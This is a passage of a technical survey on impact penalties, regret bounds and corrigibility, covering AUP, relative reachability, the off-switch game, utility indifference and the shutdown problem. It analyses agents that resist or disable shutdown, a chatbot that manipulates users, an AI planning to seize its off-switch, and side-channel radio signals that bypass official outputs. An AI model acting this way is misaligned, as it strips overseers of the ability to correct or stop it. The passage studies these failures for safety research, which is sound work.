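Suppose a robot can fetch a parcel by two routes. The short route has a reward of 10 but breaks a vase, which the reward ignores. The long route has a reward of 9 and leaves the vase intact. If breaking the vase is a loss of 5 to the user, the short route is worth only 5 to them, so a robot that takes it has a regret of 4. An impact penalty of 2 for losing the option of an intact vase lowers the short route's score to 8, so the robot takes the long route. With this penalty, the robot also takes the long route when the user doesn't care about the vase, and then it has a regret of 1.

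The designer didn't need to find out what the user thinks of vases, and the regret of 1 results from not knowing. Accepting that regret may be worthwhile. If 40 per cent of users care, the average regret is 1.6 for the short route and 0.6 for the long one. The long route is better as long as more than 20 per cent care. But the designer still has to guess at users' values to set the size of the penalty. A penalty of 2, for example, is exactly the expected loss for a designer who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of losing 5.

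### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure what an agent can still reach. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy can attain, where N is the number of steps the journey takes. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state s′:

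$$d(s;s')\;=\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big).$$

The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus β times this penalty. Because β is finite, a large enough reward can justify irreversible changes, so a robot that has to make an omelette can still break eggs.

The agent's behavior depends heavily on the choice of s′. If s′ is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one of the tests, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and the agent takes the dish off the belt because eating it is irreversible. If s′ is the state that would have resulted had the agent never acted, the agent can undo its own work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back, since the vase would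 have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use a *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. To catch delayed damage, they also work out what would happen later if the agent did nothing more.

They tested these choices in gridworlds, simple games on a small grid of squares. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and a hidden score ran from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best. In the sushi game, an agent without any penalty scored 0.8, while relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0. In the vase game, the agent without a penalty scored 0.98, while the usual discounted version of relative reachability scored 0 with the baseline of never acting. In both games, a badly designed penalty did worse than no penalty. In a third game, where the shortest path pushed a box permanently into a corner,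 the agent without a penalty scored 0 and relative reachability scored close to 1. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability did well in all three games.

Krakovna and colleagues chose β separately for each penalty and game by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best hidden score, which represents the designer's true preferences. They therefore set β using knowledge of these preferences that the agents didn't have.

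### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a list of *auxiliary* goals. Each auxiliary goal i has its own reward function. Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect for that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued the goal as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent maximises

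$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)\;=\;R(s,a)\;-\;\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The method is called *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP. Suppose the robot has two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 to it if it does nothing. Breaking the vase makes the first goal unattainable and doesn't affect the second. The fraction is 10 ÷ 20, so with a weight of λ = 4 the penalty is 2, as in the example.

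The auxiliary goals don't have to include the goal the designers should have given the agent. Turner and colleagues used 30 reward functions that assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1. The hope is that an agent that keeps its ability to pursue random goals will also keep its ability to pursue the right one. A crate stuck in a corner hinders very many goals, and in the tests as few as five random goals were enough.

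In most of the tests, the agent got a reward of 1 for reaching a target square within 20 steps, and its hidden score was that reward minus 2 if it caused the side effect. An agent that reached the target but caused the side effect therefore scored −1, a regret of 2 compared with one that reached it without the side effect. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome in each test.

| Agent | Leaves the crate movable | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Doesn't put the rescued vase back | Lets a pallet pass |
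|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, baseline of never acting | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, penalty for losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, baseline of never acting | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The successful version needed a perfect model of the game and looked nine steps ahead. A version that compared only the next step disabled the off-switch, because an agent that does nothing now could still disable it one step later. For a goal that gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, the one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1, while a comparison with being shut down would give a penalty of 250.

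The results also depend on λ, which Turner and colleagues set to 0.67. Reaching the target ends the game, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal, so success incurs the full penalty λ and leaves a net reward of 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes, and its regret is the entire value of the task.

Turner later reported in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that AUP also works in larger worlds without sacrificing performance on the intended task. These worlds are based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules.

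### Whether dangerousness is the same idea

Kosoy's definition of dangerousness compares an AI with a baseline policy, assuming that the best policy later takes over from both. When she published it, a commenter who favoured AUP thought the two ideas were very close and perhaps identical. Kosoy saw some similarity but considered them different kinds of thing, because a bound on dangerousness is a condition that any algorithm either meets or fails, while AUP is a heuristic for modifying a learning algorithm. She added that one could prove a regret bound for the AUP reward, but that it would still be a very different condition.

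The vase example supports her. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0, and that the event at which the best policy takes over comes after the delivery. If the vase is worth 5 to the user, the short route is worth 5 overall, so its dangerousness is −5. A bound on dangerousness therefore permits breaking the vase, although the penalty of 2 prevents it. If instead the vase is worth 15 and the long route's reward is only 7, the penalised robot prefers the short route, which scores 8 after the penalty but is worth −5 to the user. The short route's penalty is still 2, but its dangerousness is now 5.

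Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) draw the same distinction in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They observe that research on side effects uses the baseline to measure how much an agent changes its environment, whereas they use it to judge how well the agent performs. They cite Kosoy's comparison with an agent that always delegates as closely related. They also object to regret against the best policy because it can't distinguish a merely suboptimal agent from a harmful one. The robot with a regret of 4, for example, is suboptimal but still leaves its user better off than having no robot.

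A robot that knocks over a vase and achieves nothing does harm, but the harm is hardly catastrophic. To measure how catastrophic a result is, Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point, the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want. In the computer game Minecraft, this could be a world of randomly placed blocks where a city used to be. If the baseline is worth V₀ and the unrelated course of events V₁, a result is catastrophic to degree η when it is worth at most V₀ − η(V₀ − V₁). At η = 1, the result is worth no more than the random blocks.

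Still, the commenter had a point. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, describe an assistance game in which the user reveals the true reward function at some random later time, and the agent can learn nothing about it before then. If the chance of this happening is p at every step, the agent does best by maximising, with somewhat heavier discounting,

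$$\bar R(s)\;-\;\frac{p}{1-p}\;\mathbb E_R\Big[V_R^{*}(s^{\varnothing})-V_R^{*}(s)\Big]$$

until the user speaks. Here R̄ is the average of the reward functions the user might reveal, V*_R(s) is the most the agent could earn from state s if R turned out to be the true one, and s^∅ is the state it would be in under the baseline. The second term is an impact penalty. Its weight is about 0.01 if p is 1 per cent and 1 if p is 50 per cent, so the sooner the agent expects a correction, the more it should pay to keep its options open.

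An agent that maximises this quantity also minimises Bayesian regret, provided the designer's probabilities for the possible reward functions are right. If the event in the definition of dangerousness is the revelation, the second term in that definition is the value of behaving as this agent does until the revelation and then following the best policy for the true reward.

AUP itself doesn't follow from this result, because it penalises gains in ability, whereas the formula counts them in the agent's favour. Turner and colleagues call the choice between such variants "more of an art than a science". They tested AUP by revealing one of 1,000 random reward functions after ten steps. The AUP agent did better than an agent without a penalty for 78 per cent of the reward functions in the crate game, but for only 49 per cent in the game with the person. They don't know why the second result was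 so much weaker.

### Where each approach fails

Both approaches are vulnerable to a bad baseline. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving a car on a winding road and would crash if it did nothing. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would have spilt in the crash anyway. Against the same baseline, almost any way of driving has negative dangerousness. Kosoy can avoid this by comparing the AI with the user at the wheel, but she then needs to know how the user drives.

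AUP also discourages useful change. A robot that repairs a lift can reach more floors, and AUP penalises it as much as if it had lost access to them. Turner and colleagues accept this because an agent that escapes being switched off also gains abilities, and they want to penalise that. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative effects. Dangerousness doesn't penalise improvements, because it measures them by their value to the user.

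An impact measure can also give too small a penalty for many small effects. Suppose a room has 20 vases that the robot can break but not repair. Breaking the first rules out the half of all arrangements in which it is intact. Breaking the second rules out another quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. If only permanent losses count, relative reachability therefore gives a penalty of about 0.5 for breaking one vase and just under 1 for breaking all 20, and the last vase adds less than a millionth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, but then somebody has to say which states those are. In AUP, the total penalty can also depend on how the designer divides up time. One critic pointed out that if the agent submits three actions at once, a dangerous loss of ability in the first and a dangerous gain in the third may cancel out. A bound on dangerousness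 limits the total harm up to the chosen event, however many steps it took.

The most serious failure concerns harms that don't affect the auxiliary goals. As *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, AUP protects the agent's own options, not those of the people it affects. If the pharmacy's program sends a customer's medical record to a neighbour, the program can still do everything it could before, so the penalty may be zero. Dangerousness includes this harm if the user cares about it, but then the AI has to learn that she does, which the impact measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

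### When a low penalty means low regret

A low penalty alone guarantees nothing about regret. The robot that does nothing has no penalty, and its regret is at least 9.

To see what else one needs, let r(a) be the task reward of a whole course of action a, h(a) the harm that the reward leaves out, and d(a) the impact penalty. The true value is r(a) − h(a), but the agent chooses the a with the highest r(a) − λd(a). If a* is the course with the highest true value, simple algebra gives

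$$\text{Regret}\;\le\;\big[h(a)-\lambda d(a)\big]\;+\;\big[\lambda d(a^{*})-h(a^{*})\big].$$

The first bracket is the amount by which the harm from the agent's choice exceeds its penalty. The second is the amount by which the penalty for the best course of action exceeds its harm. For the user who doesn't care about the vase, the first is 0 and the second is 2, so the regret of 1 is within the bound. Regret is low if the penalty roughly matches the harm for both courses of action.

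A weaker assumption is enough for safety. Suppose the penalty is always at least as large as the harm, and doing nothing has no reward, penalty or harm. The agent then acts only if the reward is at least as large as the penalty, and therefore the harm, so it never leaves the user worse off than if it had done nothing. Its regret may still be large, because the penalty can deter it from a very useful course of action. Checking the assumption for a particular penalty also requires knowing something about what the user would count as harm.

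Turner and colleagues describe low regret as the goal of AUP, but the theorems in *Conservative Agency* show only that the learning process converges. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) go further and prove that a similar penalty, which uses scores from other AI systems instead of auxiliary goals, can exclude high-loss actions. If the penalty is at least c times the loss, and no action scores more than B above a harmless baseline action, then a penalty weight of B/(cε) excludes every action with a loss of ε or more. For example, with B = 10 and c = 2, a weight of 50 excludes all actions with a loss of 0.1 or more.

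They also have a method for when c is unknown. After each action, the system observes the loss ℓ, a number between 0 and 1, and adds η(ℓ − α) to the weight, where α is the average loss the designer will tolerate and η sets the speed of adjustment. The agent therefore becomes more cautious after a loss above α and less cautious after a loss below it. If a weight of 1 is enough to make the agent always choose the baseline, and the weight starts at 0 with η = 0.1, the average loss over n actions is at most α + 11/n. The average can therefore exceed the target by at most 11 percentage points after 100 actions and 0.11 percentage points after 10,000.

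In a text game where players can get ahead by lying or stealing, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a violation rate of 21.5 per cent without a penalty. With a target of 10 per cent, the rate fell to 10.9 per cent, while the average reward fell only from 54 to 49. The loss in performance was larger on 300 programming tasks in which some proposed solutions contained deliberate flaws. Holding flawed solutions to 5 per cent lowered the share of tasks solved from 29 to 14 per cent.

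This guarantee depends on seeing the losses, so it lacks the main advantage of an impact measure, which works before anyone has learned what the user minds. The guarantee also limits only an average, and Overman and Bayati consider their method poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

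## Does low regret make an agent accept correction?

Designers who have given an AI the wrong goal can still limit the damage if the AI lets them stop it. An AI is *corrigible* if it doesn't resist correction, modification or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Impact measures don't reliably make an AI corrigible, since agents using two variants of AUP disabled the off-switch in the tests.

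An AI needs no ill will to resist. As MIRI argues in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. In 2015 Nate Soares and three co-authors described what a corrigible agent should do instead. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their description as five requirements:

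1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button.
2. It doesn't stop people from pressing the button.
3. It doesn't press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it.
4. Any agents it creates also obey shutdown commands.
5. As long as nobody shuts it down, it pursues its ordinary goal.

### Corrigibility as a consequence of low regret

A regret bound might rule out resistance to correction even though it doesn't explicitly require the agent to accept correction. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* describes the argument. An AI that seized control of its off-switch would score badly by the true objective. A proof that its regret is low rules out bad scores, so the AI won't seize the switch.

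Suppose that resisting shutdown costs the user at least Δ in expected utility compared with the best policy, and that the agent's regret is at most ε. If the agent resists with probability p, its regret is at least pΔ, so

$$P(\text{resists})\;\le\;\varepsilon/\Delta.$$

If the total attainable value is 100, resisting correction reduces it by 20 and regret is at most 1, the agent resists with a probability of at most 5 per cent. If resisting reduces the value by only 0.5, the formula puts no limit on that probability. Limiting the probability of a takeover that destroys all the value to one in a million requires regret below a millionth of the total, far less than any bound in the earlier sections could guarantee over a realistic horizon.

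The argument also depends on whose utility defines regret. If the designers measure regret by the wrong reward function, an agent may need to resist correction to keep its regret low. The argument therefore works only for a bound on regret measured by the user's true utility, which the agent has to learn.

### Three responses to a shutdown

Kosoy uses an attempted shutdown to illustrate dangerousness. The AI can comply, resist without causing lasting damage, or do something irreversible to the user to prevent another attempt. Kosoy's definition compares the AI with a baseline policy of complying.

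Suppose the pharmacist tries to switch off her delivery program, believing that it earns 4 a day and that she would earn 6 on her own. After ten days, a better program takes over and earns 10 a day for another 90 days. If the old program permanently locks her out of the courier accounts, the better program can earn only 3 a day.

| Response | First 10 days | Next 90 days | Dangerousness |
|---|---|---|---|
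| Comply at once | 60 | 900 | 0 |
| Resist for two days, then comply | 56 | 900 | 4 |
| Resist for ten days, no lasting damage | 40 | 900 | 20 |
| Resist and lock her out permanently | 40 | 270 | 650 |

A bound of 5 permits only the first two responses. Harmless resistance adds to the loss only while it lasts, whereas lasting damage keeps adding to it for the rest of the future. Kosoy likewise concludes that an AI with low dangerousness might resist briefly without doing damage, but would then comply. Kosoy considers this much better than an assistance game, which guarantees nothing if all the AI's hypotheses about the user are wrong.

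However, the example assumes that the pharmacist's own values and beliefs support the shutdown. Suppose the program has sales records that would convince her that it earns 7 a day. Resisting shutdown for ten days without causing damage then has a dangerousness of −10, so the bound permits it. The program would be acting in her interest, but it would violate the first of the five requirements.

### When the agent thinks it knows better

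The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and three co-authors published in 2017, shows when an agent that wants to help will leave such decisions to a human. A robot is considering an action whose value U to the human it doesn't know. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let her decide. If she knows U and decides rationally, she allows the action only when U is positive. Waiting is then worth

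$$\mathbb E[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max\big(\mathbb E[U],\,0\big),$$

so the robot never does better by acting at once or switching itself off.

Suppose the robot gives the action a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and waiting for a human who always decides correctly is worth 6. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot prefers to act once e exceeds 40 per cent. If the robot becomes 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it waits only if the human errs less than 5 per cent of the time.

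This policy minimises Bayesian regret under the robot's beliefs. If the robot is 95 per cent sure because it has a bad model of what the human wants, it will ignore her just when she needs to correct it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) lists an inaccurate prior and human irrationality as reasons an agent in an assistance game may disobey. Nayebi cites a 2025 result that, when information is limited, giving the human more of it can make the robot less willing to wait, because the decision to wait itself conveys information.

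### Three conditions for human control

Carey and Everitt set out conditions under which shutdown protects the human. The AI first does something that may influence her, then she either requests shutdown or doesn't, and finally the AI decides whether to stop. They require the following:

- *Obedience*: whenever she requests shutdown, the AI and any agents it has created shut down.
- *Vigilance*: she requests shutdown whenever, on the information she has, letting the AI continue is worth less to her than stopping it.
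- *Caution*: shutting the AI down has an expected utility of at least 0, the neutral level. This stops the AI from protecting itself by becoming indispensable.

If all three conditions hold, the AI's expected utility to the human is never negative. She requests shutdown when continuing would be worse than stopping, and the AI obeys. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The AI's expected utility is therefore at least that of shutting it down, which caution makes non-negative. This also means that the AI's regret relative to shutdown is never positive.

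Low regret does not guarantee that an agent accepts correction, as their example of a chatbot shows. Suppose talking to the chatbot is worth 1 to half of its users and −1 to the other half, and shutdown is worth 0. An obedient chatbot stops for the users who dislike it, because they ask it to, so its expected value is 0.5. Another chatbot manipulates every user into giving the opposite of their natural instruction, then does the opposite of what they say. It stops for the same users, so its expected value is also 0.5. No policy does better, so both chatbots have zero regret, even though the second manipulates and disobeys every user.

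The difference appears if the users' values change so that they care only about being obeyed. The manipulative chatbot is then worth −1 to them, which is worse than shutting it down. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI is obedient and keeps the human vigilant if and only if it does at least as well as shutdown under every change in her values and behaviour that leaves her vigilance intact. Turner had earlier proposed this kind of robustness, which he calls *non-obstruction*, as the underlying reason for wanting corrigible AI.

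A regret bound for a single utility function can't provide this robustness. Kosoy's bounds provide part of it because they hold separately for each of the agent's hypotheses about the user. They rule out the manipulative chatbot if one of those hypotheses is that the user only wants obedience. Carey and Everitt's result covers values that the AI has never considered, but it requires a human who always stops the AI when she should.

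The paper's three conditions leave some room for manipulation. An AI could cure cancer and also manipulate the user into giving it more computing power, as long as the overall result is good enough that a vigilant person wouldn't stop it. The paper also proposes an algorithm that maximises reward subject to these conditions, but checking vigilance and caution requires the user's true utility function. As the paper points out, someone who had that function could simply build an agent to maximise it.

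### Removing the motive to resist

*Utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010 and Soares and his co-authors developed, avoids this requirement. The agent has a normal reward R_N for its task and a reward R_S for shutting down properly. If someone requests shutdown, the agent also gets a compensation of

$$\mathbb E[R_N\mid\text{no request}]\;-\;\mathbb E[R_S\mid\text{request}].$$

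If a program expects 100 when nobody interrupts it and 5 from an orderly shutdown, the compensation for shutting down is 95. The program then expects 100 either way, so it has no reason to influence whether anyone presses the shutdown button.

Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent obeys the requests it actually receives, but only under strong assumptions. The agent's indifference must be enough to keep the human vigilant, its earlier actions must leave it able to obey, every instruction must have some chance of occurring, and shutdown must be harmless. The agent can easily become unable to obey, because until the button is pressed, it plans as if nobody will ever press it. It won't spend even 1 unit on repairing a wire that matters only for shutdown, and it may create other agents that ignore the button.

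Jessica Taylor's *causal indifference* (2016) corrects this by having the agent prepare for both instructions while ignoring its own influence on which one it receives. The agent still has no reason to keep the human properly informed. If she is about to shut it down because of a false alarm, it needn't tell her that the alarm is false, even though the shutdown may harm her a great deal. Her regret can therefore be high even when the agent's own reward is as high as possible.

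In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about why it is hard to build a useful agent that is neutral about whether its shutdown button is pressed. The theorems suggest that agents satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, even at a loss to themselves.

An agent that can rank all outcomes can have a reason to cause or prevent its own shutdown. Suppose it is indifferent between earning 50 before an early shutdown and earning 100 without one. If it prefers earning 51 to earning 50 before an early shutdown, it must also prefer earning 51 with an early shutdown to earning 100 without one, so it has a reason to get itself shut down. If it would earn only 49 before an early shutdown, it has a reason to prevent the shutdown.

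Thornley proposes to solve this with an agent that has *incomplete preferences*. The agent ranks courses of events that last equally long before shutdown, but has no preference between courses of different lengths. It compares its options separately for each possible shutdown time, and rejects an option if another is at least as good for every time and better for at least one.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will shut the program down after one day. It earns 10 if that happens and 100 if it runs for ten days. It can spend 2 to reduce the chance of an early shutdown to 1 per cent. An agent that maximises expected earnings will pay, because this raises them from 55 to about 97. Thornley's agent won't, because paying leaves it with 8 instead of 10 if it is shut down early, and 98 instead of 100 if it runs for ten days.

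However, this rule doesn't forbid the agent from blocking the button when it can do so without spending anything. It is also uncertain whether developers can reliably train an agent to have such preferences. And if the early shutdown would be an accident that the user wants to avoid, the agent's refusal to spend 2 leaves her about 42 worse off. Designs of this kind allow some regret so that the agent won't resist shutdown.

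### Ranked objectives

Nayebi instead rewards deference directly. The agent has five separate utilities, in descending order of weight: waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. The low-impact utility uses a version of AUP based on the agent's beliefs about a world it can't fully observe.

The weights must be far enough apart that no gain on lower-priority terms can make up for a failure to wait. Suppose the task utility lies between −10 and 10 and has a weight of 1, low impact has a weight of 41, and truthfulness has a weight of 42. The most the agent could gain on these three by not waiting is 20 + 41 + 84 = 145. If waiting counts as +1, not waiting counts as −1, and this term has a weight of 73, then choosing not to wait lowers the total by 146.

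Nayebi proves that in a one-round off-switch game, the best policy under such weights always waits, leaves the switch usable, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects. The game's rules make the agent stop if the human then refuses permission, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent would choose to stop. Nayebi also proves that no agent maximising a single stream of reward can meet all five requirements in every environment that contains certain temptations, such as an action that permanently replaces the reward with a higher one. The one-round game contains no such action.

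If the agent only approximates this ideal, its probability of failure is at most

$$C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}),$$

where ε_ctrl is its regret by the combined utility, ε_model is the largest error in what it has learned about that utility, and C is smaller when the weights are further apart. This is the indirect argument in a precise form, with a penalty for disobedience that the designers choose themselves. If C is 0.1, for instance, a total error of 0.1 limits the probability of failure to 1 per cent.

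The theorem for many rounds is much weaker than it looks, because it covers only agents that hardly plan ahead. It requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2Wγ/(1 − γ), where W is at least the sum of the four safety weights. One of the margins is at most the smallest of these weights, so W is more than four times that margin. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, however large the weights are. A reward three rounds away then counts for less than 0.14 per cent of one now.

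Nayebi also shows that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For example, an agent might misbehave only if some given program eventually stops running. Deciding whether it will misbehave means solving the halting problem, which no program can do in general. But a randomised program can efficiently check for violations over a fixed number of steps.

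### Correction as a way to get low regret

Corrigibility can also help keep regret low. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner discusses "corrigible regret minimization", asking how well an agent can do when its designers may have given it the wrong reward function. As in Everitt and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem, no policy does well for all reward functions. But if the designers can correct the agent later and its earlier actions are reversible, its worst-case regret is bounded.

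A simple case shows how the two conditions work together. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent can get from any state to any other within D steps, and actions have no random effects. After t steps, the designers reveal the true reward function and the agent adopts it. The agent can then go to the state the best policy had reached by step t and follow that policy from there, at most D steps behind, so it loses at most t + D in total reward compared with the best policy. If t = 100 and D = 10, the agent loses at most 110 of a possible 10,000 over 10,000 steps, whatever the true reward function is.

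Without reversibility, correction may come too late. This happens in the two-button problem if the agent has to press a button before anyone reveals which one is good. Turner likewise finds environments in which no policy keeps worst-case regret low. Correction also fails if the agent refuses to adopt the new reward function, so the bound assumes corrigibility and can't be used to prove it.

### Byrnes's critique

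Byrnes finds the indirect argument suspiciously easy, because whenever he considers a design that might plausibly lead to a very capable AI, making it provably corrigible looks very hard. He can't point to a specific mistake, but he suspects that the hard part is now proving the regret bound.

His main example is Kosoy's protocol of short manoeuvres, in which the AI predicts what the user might do and how she would later judge the result. He accepts that the protocol would be safe if these predictions were accurate. But suppose the user is writing an essay on AI safety and is about to have an original idea. To predict the idea and her later opinion of it, the AI must already have had the idea and worked out its consequences.

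Byrnes doubts that an AI can invent concepts just by adjusting the probabilities of a list of hypotheses. He compares inventing concepts to playing a video game, because in both, each move opens up many others, early signs of progress are vague, and success requires trying different approaches and learning which work. He concludes that an AI that invents concepts needs reinforcement learning applied to its own thoughts. The human brain has something similar, since a person lying still in bed can have a thought that feels rewarding and leads to further thoughts.

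An AI that learns this way sets its own goals. If it is trying to understand microscope design, it may notice a link between lenses and a branch of mathematics and decide to study the mathematics first. It chooses activities it expects to improve its understanding, and it learns which of its habits of thought are productive. Byrnes argues that such a system will, by default, also discover that controlling its off-switch would help it keep learning, and will then plan how to seize the switch and carry out the plan.

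This could happen while the AI is still building the world model its safety is supposed to rest on. Anyone who wants to prove a regret bound first has to deal with this failure, as with the others on Byrnes's list, by showing that the planning process pursues the right goals and continues to as its concepts change. Byrnes thinks doing so is almost as hard as the whole problem of making advanced AI safe. Techniques that solved this problem might also make a carefully defined objective less useful, because designers could use them to give the AI the intended goals directly.

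Kosoy agrees that a capable AI must learn by choosing what to think about, but she doesn't think this invalidates her approach. She is trying to formalise it as *Turing reinforcement learning*, in which the agent chooses which programs to run on a computer. Running a program then counts as an action, so regret can include the consequences of choosing programs badly.

She also rejects the claim that a Bayesian picture leaves no room for an AI with goals of its own. Such goals appear there as harmful hypotheses in the prior, like the simulation hypothesis Christiano described. She says she is studying a class of requirements that any algorithm might satisfy, not just one that updates a list of hypotheses.

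In the comments, she goes further and claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have a Bayesian regret that vanishes as γ approaches 1, relative to some natural prior. She thinks this is true of deep learning too, though nobody can yet describe the right prior or how fast the regret shrinks. Even if she is right, this wouldn't establish safety, because a prior that is natural for a neural network may include the harmful hypotheses.

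Byrnes's objection applies to the delegation theorems in particular, because the advisor can't take over the agent's thinking. Byrnes notes that Kosoy's agent imitates what people do, not how they come to understand the world. Turing reinforcement learning would bring thoughts into the regret formula, but someone would still have to prove that the agent can choose its thoughts safely without an advisor to demonstrate safe ones.

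### Behaviour outside the official outputs

Kosoy uses the term *non-Cartesian daemons* for harmful agents that act outside the AI's official outputs, where a regret bound doesn't apply. The name refers to Descartes, who separated the mind from the physical world. A real AI runs on physical hardware, so its internal calculations can affect the world without going through those outputs.

For example, the AI might access its computer's memory in a pattern that emits radio signals. It could use those signals to disable its off-switch without choosing an official action that does so.

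Kosoy's proposal to run the AI on encrypted data addresses the problem with a safeguard outside the agent. Turing reinforcement learning instead lets the agent itself learn that running some programs is dangerous. Kosoy suggests having a weak core agent that poses little danger decide which programs a powerful computer may run. This works only if the core is too weak to produce a dangerous daemon by itself. Byrnes sets the problem aside because he thinks making the AI's official outputs safe is harder.

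### Which notion is more basic?

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy writes that corrigibility doesn't seem like an especially natural concept to her, so she expects it to be hard to formalise and build. She thinks weak versions, such as the Hippocratic principle, might be feasible.

She also sees a paradox in the usual reason for wanting corrigibility. People want to be able to correct an AI because they may have made mistakes in building it, but such mistakes could ruin its corrigibility as well as its alignment. Designers must then assume they got something right, and corrigibility has no clear meaning until they say what. She would accept splitting alignment into corrigibility and approximate alignment if designers stated the margin of error. She argues that if the margin had no limit in any direction, corrigibility and alignment would be the same thing.

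Defenders of corrigibility want protection while the AI's values are still wrong. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes the aim as building AI systems that reliably cooperate with their programmers even though they "aren't yet perfectly aligned". Max Harms goes further, arguing in Robert Wilbin's summary that developers should train an AI to accept human control as its only objective, with no moral values, because any other goal can give it a reason to resist. This is the reverse of Kosoy's approach, in which the AI accepts correction because doing so serves the user's goals.

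Corrigibility alone doesn't make an AI safe. *Simplifying Corrigibility* points out that an AI could obey every shutdown command and still start a nuclear war or steer an asteroid into the Earth before anyone gave one. Nayebi proves formally that a policy can meet the requirements of the one-round game and still have negative expected utility for the human. Kosoy agrees that corrigibility isn't sufficient, and adds that it isn't strictly necessary either, since an AI could in theory resist a change and be right. In practice, though, she would regard resistance as an enormous red flag.

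Carey and Everitt's theorem partly meets Kosoy's demand for a stated margin. It allows the AI to be completely wrong about the human's values, as long as the AI obeys and the human remains vigilant. A subjective regret bound instead allows the user to overlook dangers, as long as the AI has learned her values and beliefs well enough. Testing whether a system stops on command is usually much easier than testing whether it has learned someone's values, which favours corrigibility as a first safeguard. But Carey and Everitt warn that shutdown becomes hard to define for advanced systems. Cutting the power may be dangerous if the AI runs an electricity network, and useless if it has already passed its work to other agents.

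## When the true world is outside the agent's hypotheses

Kosoy's delegation theorems assume *realizability*, meaning that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly right about the environment and the advisor. The theorems guarantee nothing without this assumption, which fails for an AI too weak to model its user and, to some degree, for every agent that people could build.

### Why no real agent has a true hypothesis

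An agent can use a hypothesis only if it can compute, at least roughly, what would happen if the hypothesis were true and which policy would then be best. The physical world is far too complicated for an agent to do this with an exact model of it. A storeroom with 100 objects, each in one of ten conditions, has 10^100 possible states, and regret bounds like UCRL2's grow in proportion to the number of states. Appel and Kosoy (2025) add in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any family of hypotheses containing an exact description of physical law would be intractably large.

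The agent is also part of the world. A complete description of the pharmacy would include the computer that runs the delivery program, and therefore the program's own calculations about the pharmacy.

Other agents can also put the true world outside an agent's hypotheses. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who play rock-paper-scissors every day and each assume that the other chooses moves with fixed probabilities. Each adapts to what they learn about the other, so their probabilities change and both assumptions are false. Bob could add learners like Alice to his hypotheses, but to do well against them he may need a more sophisticated strategy, which Alice's hypotheses don't include.

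The *grain of truth problem*, which is still open, is to find a broad, natural class of strategies that includes one with low regret against the whole class. AIXI faces the same problem because it considers only computable environments, and a world containing a second AIXI isn't computable. A partial solution gives all the agents a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. But there are many such oracles and the agents must all use the same one, so someone must coordinate their designs in advance.

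### How a Bayesian learner goes wrong

Suppose the pharmacy's program has two hypotheses, each of which is right about one courier.

| | Courier A on time | Courier B on time |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 60% | 80% |
| Hypothesis 1 | 60% | 50% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 10% | 80% |

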